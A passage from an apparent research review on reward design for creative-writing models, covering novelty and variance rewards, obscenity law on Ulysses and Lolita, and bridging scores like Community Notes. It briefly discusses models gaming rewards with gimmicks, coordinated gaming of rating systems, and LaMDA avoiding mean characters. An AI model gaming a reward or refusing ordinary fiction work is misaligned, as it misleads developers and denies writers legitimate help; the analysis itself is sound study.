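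People choose the winner before either method applies its weights, and this is the main protection against gimmicks. The weights set how much the model learns from a pair, but they can't turn a rejected text into a preferred one. A baffling response gets a large weight only if raters have already scored it above something else. A variance reward lacks this protection because its bonus is added directly to the score and can lift a disliked work above a liked one.

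### What the tests measured

Chung and colleagues report good results. Given a prompt in which someone tells a trembling new king that he is king now, GPT-4o repeatedly wrote about a newly crowned ruler's self-doubt, while their model's stories included a president who can't bring himself to take a life and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them, and the majority of three votes decided each comparison.

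| Comparison | Set with the best story | More diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation-weighted model against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Deviation-weighted model against ordinary preference training | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

Raters could also answer that it was hard to decide. The 50% to 34% result was not statistically significant, so the only clear advantage in quality is over GPT-4o, and part of that may come simply from training on Reddit stories. The question also favours varied sets. Raters looked for the set with the most interesting, highest-quality writing, and a varied set is more likely to contain one excellent story even when its average quality is no higher.

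The larger problem in judging gimmicks is that the raters read summaries, because eight full stories would have been too much to take in. A summary includes plot elements such as the bear prince but not the story's actual sentences, so the raters could not have noticed an overused metaphor. The automatic quality score covered the full text, but it came from a reward model that predicts Reddit upvotes. That model scored stories by GPT-4o and similar systems above the human-written ones, so a high score from it doesn't rule out gimmicks.

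In one condition, where the training data had at most four stories per prompt, the model's quality score fell below that of a model with ordinary preference training, probably because so many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or choosing the highest-rated stories as the winners raised quality again. Both changes reduced diversity somewhat, but the model's stories were still more varied than those of a model with ordinary training.

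The weighting might not have stopped R1's habits anyway. Before training starts, it compares each story only with other people's stories for the same prompt. It would not penalize a model for putting an uncoiling shadow into every story if the shadow was unusual for each individual prompt.

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained a model on 42,058 pairs taken from psychological tests of creativity. In automatic tests, each version of the model scored highest on the trait it was trained for, without a considerable drop in the quality score, and most of the gain came at a λ of 0.5. Human raters made 320 blind comparisons on one task, sentence completion, using four prompts. These comparisons were spread across five versions of the model and four competitors, so each pairing had only about 16. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat every competitor. The version also trained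 for quality did slightly worse, but the raters judged only overall creativity, so this doesn't show that its writing was worse.

Ismayilzada and colleagues also kept only responses whose raters fully agreed about creativity, which excluded the divisive work that a variance reward would favour. They acknowledge that this may hide real disagreement. They also report that their models seemed more likely to write unsafe or toxic text, even for prompts that didn't ask for it. They describe this as an impression and give no rates. Their data included tests of malevolent creativity, which ask people for harmful ideas, so the toxicity may have come from those examples and not from the reward for novelty. But it is some evidence that training a model to be more original can make it more offensive, even when nobody rewards offence.

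In an outside test on stories, *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) found a clearer drawback to Ismayilzada and colleagues' method. It compared an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained by that method with the ordinary version. GPT-5 mini scored relevance, coherence and fluency from 1 to 5, and a reward model based on human preferences scored writing quality from 1 to 10.

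| Measure | Ordinary Llama | Trained for creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.99 | 3.09 |
| Coherence | 3.69 | 3.45 |
| Fluency | 4.09 | 4.02 |
| Writing quality | 5.93 | 6.09 |
| Difference in plot between stories (0 means identical) | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The plots varied more, and the reward model rated the prose no worse. The main loss was that the stories answered the prompt less well, a flaw that the small judges in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study usually failed to detect. A developer who checked only the writing-quality score would have thought that training had improved everything.

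Sahu and colleagues' own method uses no novelty score. They combine a preference-trained model with its version from before that training, use the earlier version to choose words where many continuations are plausible, and then train a single model to imitate the combination. Three student annotators found its five-sentence stories more creative than ordinary Llama's in 70.3% of comparisons. On the 14 prompts that all three judged, their agreement about creativity was high (0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Their agreement about quality was below chance (−0.17), so Sahu and colleagues left quality out of the human results. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that raters can agree on which stories are unusual without agreeing on which are good.

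None of these evaluations reports asking anyone to return to a story later. They measured first impressions of creativity, variety or interest, which an eyeball kick is good at producing.

### Less predictable stories that fell apart

Nik Khah and Bahreini had a practical reason to read their stories closely. They wanted pairs that differed in predictability but not in quality, so that they could find out which ones a judge preferred. With Zephyr's final model as the writer and 12 prompts for very short stories, they tried three ways of getting less predictable work:

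- They asked for a response that the model would give with a probability below 10%.
- They raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely, from 1.0 to 1.3.
- They wrote several ordinary stories for each prompt and selected the least predictable.

Asking the model for surprising stories made them slightly more predictable on average, and only 11 of 29 moved in the intended direction. Nik Khah and Bahreini think the model produced melodrama, with apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms, which is what another language model would predict in a story meant to be surprising. R1's shadows and whispers could have a similar origin, since writing can be both showy and conventional.

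The other two routes did make stories less predictable, higher temperature by a lot and selection by a little. The two researchers then read four pairs from each route without knowing which story was which. They scored coherence, completeness and fit to the prompt together on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Route | Stories meant to be less predictable | Their partners |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
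| Selection | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

In one story generated at high temperature, a map shows a river. In the next line, the river hasn't existed for centuries, and the speaker asks how it can be missing from the map. In one of the selected stories, a clock is first a neon display and then a metal ball.

Across both routes, the raters thought the more predictable story was better in six of eight pairs and more creative in six of eight. This is thin evidence because the raters were the researchers, they settled each score by discussion, and they chose the most extreme pairs for the selection route. One of the high-temperature stories was also more predictable than its partner. The less predictable stories had a median coherence of 4, slightly above the 3.75 of the others, and included the story that scored 4.5. They weren't consistently worse, but three of the eight scored 2 or below,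 and all three had breaks in their logic. Only one of the eight more predictable stories scored that low, and it read fluently but seems not to have followed its prompt.

Nik Khah and Bahreini changed how a fairly weak model sampled its words, or selected from text it had already written, but they did not train it either. Chung and colleagues did train, using unusual stories that people had liked. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A model can learn to be unusual from good unusual examples, but choosing text only because it is improbable brings in a lot of mistakes. Rewarding reader disagreement is probably closer to choosing improbable text unless something else maintains quality, because contradictions that only some readers notice also divide them.

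### A minimum for quality

Nik Khah and Bahreini decided in advance that every story meant to be less predictable had to score at least 3, with a median of at least 4. Both methods of making stories less predictable failed this test. A training reward could similarly give the novelty bonus only to stories that reach a minimum quality. In the invented example below, quality runs from 1 to 10 and novelty from 0 to 10.

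| Story | Quality | Novelty | Quality + novelty | Bonus only if quality is at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Inventive | 7 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Word salad | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Barely coherent | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Adding the two scores ranks the word salad above the competent story. The floor corrects this, but the barely coherent story ranks first under both rules. Training with the floor would therefore encourage a model to write barely acceptable stories, much as the creators in *Clickbait vs. Quality* add as many tricks as their readers will tolerate.

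Raising the floor to 7 would rank the inventive story first. But if the floor is an average rating, a high one also excludes much of the work that a variance reward is meant to find, such as the story with five 10s and five 2s, which has a mean of 6. A floor on coherence, completeness and fit to the prompt would exclude less of this work, because a reader can dislike a story and still agree that it is coherent. The widow's inventory of the shed might pass, although some readers would say that a list isn't a complete story.

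Such a floor would catch the vanishing river and probably Heilig's eschaton, if people apply it. Small judge models that fail to detect when a story answers the wrong prompt would let too much through, and larger ones that rate nonsense highly might too. Even with careful human readers, the floor would pass a fluent partisan monologue or a well-constructed joke about an ethnic group. It would also pass a coherent story with a serpent of smoke under the table, even if a hundred other stories had used the same image.

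## When does shock belong to a work's merit?

Requiring a minimum level of coherence doesn't exclude well-made offensive work, so a designer might also penalize offence. This would lower the score of the office comedy built on an ethnic slur, but also the scores of James Joyce's *Ulysses* and Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, which governments banned and many critics now count among the best novels of the twentieth century.

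### The trials of *Ulysses*

*Ulysses* follows several people through one day in Dublin in June 1904, largely through their passing thoughts. Before Joyce had finished it, Margaret Anderson and Jane Heap printed parts of it in their small New York magazine, *The Little Review*, and in 1921 a court convicted them of obscenity. The case concerned an episode in which Leopold Bloom has a sexual encounter with Gerty MacDowell on a beach without touching her (Gillers, 2007, *A Tendency to Deprave and Corrupt*). The objection was to masturbation, according to The Rosenbach's *James Joyce's Ulysses Collection*.

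American courts at the time often used an English test from 1868, which asked whether a text tended to "deprave and corrupt" people open to immoral influences. Judges and juries had to guess how the most susceptible readers would react, without hearing from experts, and some courts let them judge a whole book by its offending paragraphs alone.

Joyce wrote the first half of the beach episode in the gushing style of the romances Gerty likes, so Bloom appears as a handsome stranger with a secret sorrow. The second half switches to Bloom's blunt thoughts, and when Gerty leaves, he sees that she limps. Without Bloom's masturbation, the episode would still have two styles, but it would lose the clash between Gerty's romance and what he is doing.

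No American publisher risked *Ulysses* until Random House took it up in 1932 and contested the seizure of an imported copy. Woolsey (1933), the trial judge in *United States v. One Book Called "Ulysses"*, read the whole novel once and the disputed passages several times. He found it disgusting in many places but found no "dirt for dirt's sake". He thought Joyce's characters would naturally use the words people objected to, and that each word added to the picture like a piece of a mosaic. He then asked two friends, separately and without telling them his decision, whether the book met the legal definition of obscenity. Both said it didn't. Gillers calls the opinion "an abysmal example of judicial reasoning", and two friends of the judge are a poor sample of readers. But both had read the whole book and answered a more precise question than whether they liked it.

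The government appealed and lost. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. One Book Entitled Ulysses by James Joyce* (1934), Judge Augustus Hand conceded that long passages were obscene by any fair definition and that the book "justly may offend many". He ruled for it anyway because those passages helped show what the characters were thinking. He found Molly Bloom's closing monologue pitiful and tragic rather than lustful, and doubted that the obscene lines in *Romeo and Juliet* were as necessary to that play as hers were to the novel. Hand also treated critics' esteem as evidence. The defence had collected letters attesting to the novel's artistic value, according to The Morgan Library & Museum's *Judge Woolsey's Book Review*.

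In his dissent, Judge Manton listed the pages he found objectionable and thought that everyone who read them should agree they were obscene. He believed literature exists to cheer, console and ennoble ordinary people, so the effect on the community had to outweigh whatever a few sophisticated readers gained. He therefore treated the passages' role in the novel as irrelevant. A penalty for offence would similarly count readers' reactions and ignore the purpose of the offending passage.

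Gillers also points out that nobody will ever know what writers and artists altered or never made because of the old test. If a model were trained to avoid offence, readers likewise would not know what it had left out of its work.

### Humbert's fancy prose

*Lolita* is a harder case. Its narrator, Humbert Humbert, marries a widow to get near her twelve-year-old daughter, Dolores Haze. After the mother dies, he takes Dolores on a long trip across the United States and repeatedly rapes her. American publishers rejected the manuscript, and a Paris firm known for erotica published it in 1955. The novelist Graham Greene named it one of the best books of the year. John Gordon, editor of the *Sunday Express*, replied that it was the filthiest book he had ever read, and France banned it in 1956. When it came out in the United States in 1958, Orville Prescott of the *New York Times* wrote that it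 wasn't worth reading, both because it was dull and because it was repulsive. Some later critics, many of them feminists, have objected that Humbert controls the story so completely that readers have mistaken child abuse for romance.

*Lolita* has little explicit sex and almost no coarse language, as an invented psychologist notes in the mock foreword, citing Woolsey's ruling on *Ulysses*. The offence comes from seeing events through Humbert, who is funny and learned, and who warns the reader early on that a murderer can be relied on for fancy prose. He uses this ornate style to disguise what he is doing, so it has a purpose even though it can look like the flashy prose that models write. The reader still learns some of the facts, such as that the girl sobs every night once he pretends to be asleep. The critic Lionel Trilling wrote in 1958 that readers are shocked to notice how far they have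 gone along with Humbert. If he were cruder, readers would condemn him more easily and the novel would lose that effect.

Shock plays different roles in *Ulysses* and *Lolita*. In *Ulysses* it was mostly a by-product of frankness. Few readers today are scandalised by Bloom on the beach, and the episode still works. *Lolita* works only if readers are still appalled, because someone who felt no revulsion would have missed what the prose conceals. A penalty for offence would therefore punish both books, *Ulysses* for its first readers' habits and *Lolita* for achieving its intended effect.

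Bad books can use this defence too, since anyone who writes a leering story about a child can claim to be exposing the narrator. The author's stated aims don't settle the matter either, since Nabokov wrote in an afterword that *Lolita* had no moral. A reader has to judge from the text whether readers are meant to see through the narrator's disguise.

### "Transgressive" writing and a cautious model

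Professional writers have complained that language models are too tame to help with this kind of work. For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022) commissioned 13 published writers to spend eight weeks on a short story using Wordcraft, a text editor built on Google's language model LaMDA. One of them, Ken Liu, told the researchers that good writing that makes a reader stop and take notice is "transgressive", and that a good writing partner is too.

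LaMDA's developers trained it on conversations that annotators had labelled safe and sensible. The poet Michelle Taransky found that it strongly tended to avoid showing people doing mean things, and Ippolito and colleagues write that a literary world without mean characters is unlikely to be very interesting. They conclude that the aims of building a safe chatbot and building a writing assistant partly conflict.

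Other complaints had less to do with safety. Joseph Mosconi wanted metaphors that were "not quite sensible". When Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas was writing a lesbian romance, the system kept suggesting that she add a man or have the women talk about friendship. The researchers suspected such scenarios were rare in the training data.

These are the opinions of a small group about a model from 2022, and the study didn't compare LaMDA with a version without the safety training. "Transgressive" could also mean several things. A writer can break a literary convention without offending anyone, and can write a cruel character without insulting the reader. The writers' complaints are a reason to leave a model free to do both, but not to reward it for causing offence.

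### Whether a moral fault can improve a work

Philosophers disagree about how a work's moral faults affect its value as art. Autonomism is the view that they don't affect it at all. Jane Heap, one of the convicted editors, came close to this view when she wrote that the only question about *Ulysses* was whether it was a work of art. A standard argument for autonomism is that people can admire the camera work and editing in *Triumph of the Will*, Leni Riefenstahl's film glorifying the Nazis, while detesting its purpose. This suggests that they are judging two separate things. But many works depend on a moral response. A tragedy fails as a tragedy if its hero is too vile to pity, and nobody could detect that failure without making a moral judgment.

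Moralists hold that moral faults can make a work worse as art. In *Moderate Moralism* (1996), Noël Carroll argues that this happens when the faults prevent the audience from responding as the work requires. One of his examples is Bret Easton Ellis's *American Psycho*, a novel about a murderous banker. Ellis intended satire, but many readers were too horrified by the killings to find them funny. James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean replied in *Moderate Autonomism* (1998) that Carroll treats two faults as one. They argue that failed satire is an artistic fault and inviting readers to enjoy cruelty is a moral one, and that the two remain separate even when they have the same cause.

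Immoralists go further and claim that a moral fault can sometimes make a work better. Matthew Kieran argues in *Forbidden Knowledge* (2003) that imagining the world from a corrupt point of view can teach us things that a decent one would hide. A. W. Eaton's *Robust Immoralism* (2012) discusses "rough heroes", deeply wicked characters whom the audience comes to like anyway. Keeping an audience both attracted and repelled takes great skill, and Eaton counts it as an artistic achievement. Humbert in *Lolita* is one such character. The usual objection is that his outlook isn't the novel's. If the book draws readers into sympathy with him to show them how easily it happened, that is a moral merit, which a moralist can also admire.

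None of these positions justifies penalising a work simply because it offends. Autonomists ignore moral faults, moralists must show that a moral fault damages the work, and readers can take offence at a book that has no moral fault. Immoralism doesn't justify rewarding a work simply because it offends either, because Kieran and Eaton praise what particular works achieve through their immorality.

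### Shock as a gimmick

A shocking passage can be faulted as a gimmick as well as on moral grounds. In *Theory of the Gimmick* (2020), the literary critic Sianne Ngai argues that a gimmick seems to work too hard, because it strains for our attention, and too little, because it is a shortcut that saves somebody effort. She connects our irritation with gimmicks to ordinary doubts about labour and price in a capitalist economy, such as the suspicion that a clever kitchen gadget is worth less than it costs. When we call something a gimmick, we usually also imagine other people falling for it.

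The slur in the office comedy fits this description well. It gets the strongest reaction in the story and probably took the least writing. The sex in Joyce's beach episode also gets a strong reaction, but it depends on the pages of parody before it and of Bloom's thoughts after it.

Readers may disagree, though, about how much a device contributes to a work. Hand wrote that page after page of *Ulysses* is, or seems to be, incomprehensible, and a reader who gives up there could reasonably suspect a stunt. Woolsey found the book brilliant and dull by turns, and recommended reading several other books to understand it. Someone who rates a story after one quick reading may not be able to tell a shortcut from a device whose purpose becomes clear later.

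### What anger at a picture records

Psychologists have studied offense at art mainly through appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person interprets an event as well as on the event itself. In *Anger, Disgust, and the Negative Aesthetic Emotions*, Silvia and Brown (2007) asked people to look at pictures and report their feelings and interpretations. Viewers tended to feel angry when they judged that a picture violated their values and was meant to offend, and disgusted when they judged that it violated their values and was unpleasant.

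So an angry rating may partly record a guess about the artist's motives. Two viewers with the same values could react differently to the same picture because one sees a sincere attempt and the other a stunt. Woolsey also began by guessing at motives when he looked for "the leer of the sensualist" in *Ulysses* and did not find it. When a model writes a story, it's less clear whose motives a reader would consider. The reader might blame the developer or the person who typed the prompt, or might assume the offence was an accident.

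The study measured interpretations and feelings together, so it can't show which came first. Some people may get angry and then decide the artist was trying to upset them. Looking at a picture is also quicker than reading a novel, where evidence of the author's purpose builds up over hundreds of pages.

In later experiments with controversial photographs, anger and disgust predicted whether viewers chose to receive a controversial postcard as a gift. But someone who turns down a postcard because they don't want to own the picture might still think it is well made.

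### Whether artists have to keep getting stronger

What shocks people also changes over time. In *The Clockwork Muse* (1990), the psychologist Colin Martindale argued that this happens because people habituate, responding less to something the more often they meet it. Artists who want attention therefore can't repeat what worked for their predecessors. Each generation has to raise what Martindale called arousal potential, the power of a work to stimulate through qualities such as novelty, complexity and surprise. At first, artists do this within the existing style by using more dreamlike and far-fetched combinations. When they have nearly exhausted the style, they change its rules, which for a while lets them be novel without being so far-fetched.

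Martindale tested this on several centuries of British poetry, using a computer to measure how varied and unpredictable the wording was and to count words associated with dreamlike thought. Unpredictability rose over time, while dreamlike imagery rose and fell in waves that he matched to changes of style. He reported similar patterns in other arts.

The theory is relevant to a variance reward. If the same people rate hundreds of a model's stories, an insult that divided them in the first week might leave them all indifferent by the tenth, and the model would have to write a more offensive one to keep its score.

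But the evidence for such an escalation is weaker than the theory implies. A poem can be worded very unpredictably without shocking anybody. Poets also resemble the poets just before them, which can make a trend look more reliable than it is. Martindale gave social causes a small role, which seems wrong, at least for sexual content. Gillers describes how frankness about sex in American art and fiction went from almost no legal protection in 1900 to virtually no restrictions in 2000. Writers may have become more explicit because they no longer risked prison, and not only because their readers were bored. In experiments on taste, Martindale and two colleagues also found that people's liking depended more on how meaningful something was to them than on its arousal potential, so artists may have other ways to hold an audience.

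### The Miller test

American obscenity law is a rare attempt at a rule that separates offensive work with merit from offensive work without it. The current rule comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four, according to Teaching American History's *Miller v. California*. Marvin Miller had mass-mailed advertisements for sexually explicit books and a film. One envelope went to a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened it and complained to the police.

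Under the test, a work is obscene only if all three of these statements are true:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, which means roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. The work shows sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

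A conviction therefore requires offence, but offence alone is never enough. A work with serious value is protected however offensive it is. The word "serious" matters because an earlier version of the test required prosecutors to prove that a work was "utterly without redeeming social value", which the Supreme Court considered almost impossible. In a footnote, the Court added that a quotation from Voltaire at the front of an obscene book won't save it. The justices had foreseen a kind of reward hacking, in which a publisher adds a token literary passage just to pass the test.

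The test left it unclear whose opinion of value should count. In 1983, police in Rockford, Illinois, bought magazines from attendants at two adult bookstores. At the attendants' trials, the judges told juries to decide whether the magazines had value by asking how ordinary adults in Illinois would see them. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. Juries may use community standards for the first two parts of the test, but for the third they must ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work. The justices reasoned that the Constitution protects ideas most people reject, and that a work's value likewise doesn't vary with local acceptance. They added that a work can pass even if only a minority believes it has serious value. They sent the convictions back to the state court to decide whether the mistake had affected the outcome.

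Under this arrangement, the community decides what is offensive, but a minority can be right about what is valuable. Neither a mean-preference reward nor a variance reward separates these two judgments, because both use one overall rating from each reader.

Two justices doubted that the "reasonable person" standard could determine whether a work has serious value. Justice Scalia, who accepted the rule as the best reading of *Miller*, thought that nobody could assess literary value objectively, since accomplished people have found literature in Dada and art in a picture of a soup can. Justice Stevens objected that reasonable people disagree about value, and that a juror might assume the majority is more reasonable. He quoted a legal scholar's remark that neither *Ulysses* nor *Lady Chatterley's Lover* would appeal to most of the population. Stevens wanted to protect any work in which some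 reasonable people could find serious value. Scalia answered that taste is so unpredictable that somebody could find serious value in any work.

Their dispute would matter even more to a reward designer than to a court. A court only has to decide whether to punish someone, so it can set a low bar for value and leave everything above it alone. A reward designer has to rank the works above the bar, and the *Miller* test doesn't help with that. The test also covers only sexual material, so it wouldn't apply to the ethnic joke or the partisan monologue. Obscenity prosecutions had become rare by the 1980s, as Gillers notes, so few recent verdicts could show how well the test separates good work from bad.

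### Three questions for a reader

The courts' experience suggests asking readers three questions: whether the work offended them, whether it was well made, and whether the offence served the work. The answers would separate readers who were insulted from those who were bored. The published opinions of some early readers show how the answers can differ.

| Reader | Did it offend? | Was it well made? | Did the offence serve it? |
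|---|---|---|---|
| Woolsey on *Ulysses* | Yes, in many places | Yes | Yes |
| Manton on *Ulysses* | Yes | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Trilling on *Lolita* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prescott on *Lolita* | Yes | No | No sign that he thought so |

The answers aren't independent. Prescott may have found *Lolita* dull partly because it repelled him, and admirers may invent a purpose for a passage they simply enjoyed. Asking what the work would lose without the offensive part would probably make the third question more concrete. The Voltaire quotation could be cut without loss, and so could a campaign speech in the story about the widow's shed, but removing Humbert's charm would take away most of *Lolita*.

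It also matters who is answering. A partisan who agrees with an attack on the other side wasn't offended by it, and will probably say that it served the story. A more useful reader is someone like Woolsey, who was disgusted but still thought that the words belonged there. Any given story may have few such readers, and some of them will need to read it twice. For example, the foreword to *Lolita* mentions that a Mrs Richard F. Schiller died in childbirth, but a first-time reader can't know that she is Dolores Haze.

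## Which safeguards could separate divisive content from ambitious work?

Some online systems automatically look for the kind of approval Woolsey gave *Ulysses*, from someone who might have been expected to object. They use bridging, which scores content by approval from people who usually disagree. The best-documented example is Community Notes, X's fact-checking system. Users write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

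### How Community Notes scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the scoring model, which they built when Twitter still used that name for the feature. The model doesn't know anyone's politics. It starts from a record of who rated what, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

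- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept is one person's leniency.
- The note intercept is how helpful people find the note beyond what the other terms predict.
- The two factors are positions on a line of viewpoints. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, their product raises the prediction, and if they are on opposite sides, it lowers it.

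The model learns these positions from the ratings, so people who judge the same notes alike end up close together. Training finds the numbers that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. The penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03), so the model attributes a rating to viewpoint wherever possible. A note counts as helpful only if its intercept reaches 0.40.

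Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and their factors are fixed at +1 on one side and −1 on the other.

| Ten ratings | Share helpful | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people from one side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.08 |
| Five people from each side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.49 |
| One side "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, the model could attribute the approval to the note itself or to the viewpoint that the note shares with its raters. Viewpoint has the smaller penalty, so the model attributes five times as much of the approval to it. In the second row, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, because any note factor that raised the predictions for one side would lower them for the other. Only the second note passes, whereas Twitter's earlier rule would have published both because it accepted any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful.

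The original system also filtered its raters. After a first run, it dropped people whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time and people whose own notes had done badly, about half of the raters in total, and then ran again. These filters may make sense for fact-checking, but with fiction readers they would remove people with unusual taste, and a variance reward is supposed to find the work those people love.

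### Whether the system works

Wojcik and colleagues tested the model in surveys of Twitter users. Democrats found its notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by the 84% rule and similar baselines, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. In a later survey, people who saw the selected notes were 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, with no significant difference between the parties. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. The researchers all worked for Twitter, and they compared the model with the 84% rule using the same survey they had used to choose the algorithm, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

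How people write after the reward changes matters more for a writing model. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after Twitter replaced the 84% rule, a change announced to contributors in a banner. Afterwards, the estimated positions of both notes and raters were less sharply divided into two camps, including among people active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators scored the later notes higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), though with 160 notes the difference wasn't statistically significant. Other things on Twitter also changed in those months, so this is only suggestive evidence that a bridging reward makes writers less partisan.

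The system also approves few notes, and its approval often doesn't last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that X had displayed only 10% of 437,396 notes, and that 30.2% of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status. After a note was displayed, people with views similar to its author's added more support, and people with opposing views added more negative ratings.

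Coordinated groups can game the scores too. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push as many as 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. Some of the researchers work on Community Notes and have since added protections. Coordination is less of a risk for a developer who pays and assigns raters than for one who collects votes from the public.

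### Training a model to bridge

Researchers have already proposed bridging as a training reward. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests training a reward model to predict how different types of user would rate a note, then using the note intercept calculated from those predictions to reward a model that writes notes. An earlier experiment, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that small groups with differing opinions would endorse. People preferred its statements to several strong alternatives, including opinions written by individual participants.

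Language models can also do reasonably well under the live system. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of the notes from a system based on a language model reached helpful status on X, a higher rate than that of 85% of individual human writers. In another comparison in the paper, human notes reached that status more often, although the model's notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings.

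These results concern factual notes and statements of common ground, where broad approval is the aim. The proposal also depends on predicting different kinds of people accurately. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) warns that using several models to simulate a population does not produce several distinct populations. If the simulated left-wing and right-wing readers share one model's taste, a story could appear to bridge a divide even if no real reader on either side approved of it.

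### What plain bridging does to the distinctive story

In the first worked example, the competent story gets ten 7s, the distinctive and partisan works each get five 10s and five 4s, and the offensive piece gets five 9s and five 1s. If the panel has equal numbers from each political side, and liking the distinctive story or the offensive jokes has nothing to do with politics, the equivalent of the note intercept is roughly the average rating. The competent, distinctive and partisan works therefore all score 7, and the offensive piece scores 5.

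Bridging changes the scores when the panel is lopsided. If eight of ten readers share the monologue's politics, its average rises to 8.8, but a score that accounts for viewpoint stays near 7. A stricter rule could use the lower of the two sides' averages, which would give the monologue a 4 and leave the other three works' scores unchanged.

The distinctive story about the widow's shed, with five 10s and five 2s, scores 6 under both rules and so ranks below the competent story. Plain bridging removes the reward for partisanship by removing the reward for all division, so the designer again ends up favouring work that nobody minds.

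Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) warn in *Bridging Systems*, a survey of bridging methods, that rewarding approval from diverse people may encourage shallow content such as cat videos. X's Community Notes uses bridging to decide which notes to publish, and Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) calculate in *Two Fault Lines* that it published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.7% of those about immigration. A fiction model trained with a bridging reward could similarly learn to avoid difficult subjects.

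For Ovadya and Thorburn, the goal of bridging is to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides without eliminating disagreement. They distinguish destructive conflict, which can lead to violence and makes cooperation harder, from productive conflict, in which people keep disagreeing with some respect for each other. Readers who argue about whether the shed story is moving or dull probably do no harm, and may understand it better afterwards. A monologue that teaches one side to despise the other is destructive even if its admirers enjoy it.

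The shape of the ratings can't show which of these is happening. Ovadya and Thorburn review one signal, response bimodality, that gives content a worse score when its ratings cluster at both ends of the scale. This is nearly the opposite of a variance reward, and it would penalise the distinctive story and the monologue equally. A designer also needs to know who is on each side. Ovadya and Thorburn list as an open question how to tell deep political divides from benign ones, such as that between librarians and people who like fishing.

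### Removing politics from the spread

If a designer knew each reader's politics, a variance reward could ignore the political part of the disagreement and reward the rest. The following adaptation is an invented illustration, not a method that researchers have tested:

1. Record each reader's political position as +1 or −1.
2. For each work, calculate how much the ratings rise or fall with that position.
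3. Subtract this political part from every rating.
4. Take the SD of the adjusted ratings, multiply it by w, and add it to the mean.

Suppose readers also differ in taste, again +1 or −1, and that taste is unrelated to politics. They rate the partisan piece 7 + 3 × politics and the distinctive story 7 + 3 × taste. With equal numbers of all four kinds of reader, the adjustment works like this:

| Politics | Taste | Partisan piece | Adjusted | Distinctive story | Adjusted |
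|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| +1 | −1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| −1 | −1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The partisan piece has no spread left and scores 7, the same as the competent story. The distinctive story keeps its SD of 3 and scores 7 + 3w. The partisan piece and the distinctive story tied at every w under the ordinary variance reward, but now any positive w puts the distinctive story ahead.

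If a campaign speech in the middle of the shed story pleased one side exactly as much as it annoyed the other, it would no longer raise the model's reward. It wouldn't lower the reward either, so training would do little to stop a model that already wrote such speeches. The adjustment also doesn't account for detractors whose anger isn't political, so a large w still rewards the model for provoking them.

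### When the sides are hard to separate

Taste and politics are probably at least somewhat related. Suppose their correlation is 0.5, which here means that three quarters of one side and one quarter of the other like the distinctive story. The adjustment subtracts the gap between the sides as political, although nobody was reacting to politics. With a correlation of ρ, the remaining SD is 3√(1 − ρ²).

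| Correlation between taste and politics | Remaining SD | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |

A correlation of 0.5 between taste and politics therefore lowers the story's score by less than half a point. The loss becomes serious only when the two are almost perfectly correlated, as they might be for experimental writing that only one political side reads.

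Mistakes about readers' politics do more damage. Suppose the designer mislabels one reader in ten on each side. The recorded positions then have a correlation of 0.8 with the true ones, and by the same formula the partisan piece keeps an SD of 1.8, so 60% of the bonus for partisanship remains. At w = 1 the piece scores 8.8, well ahead of the competent story's 7.

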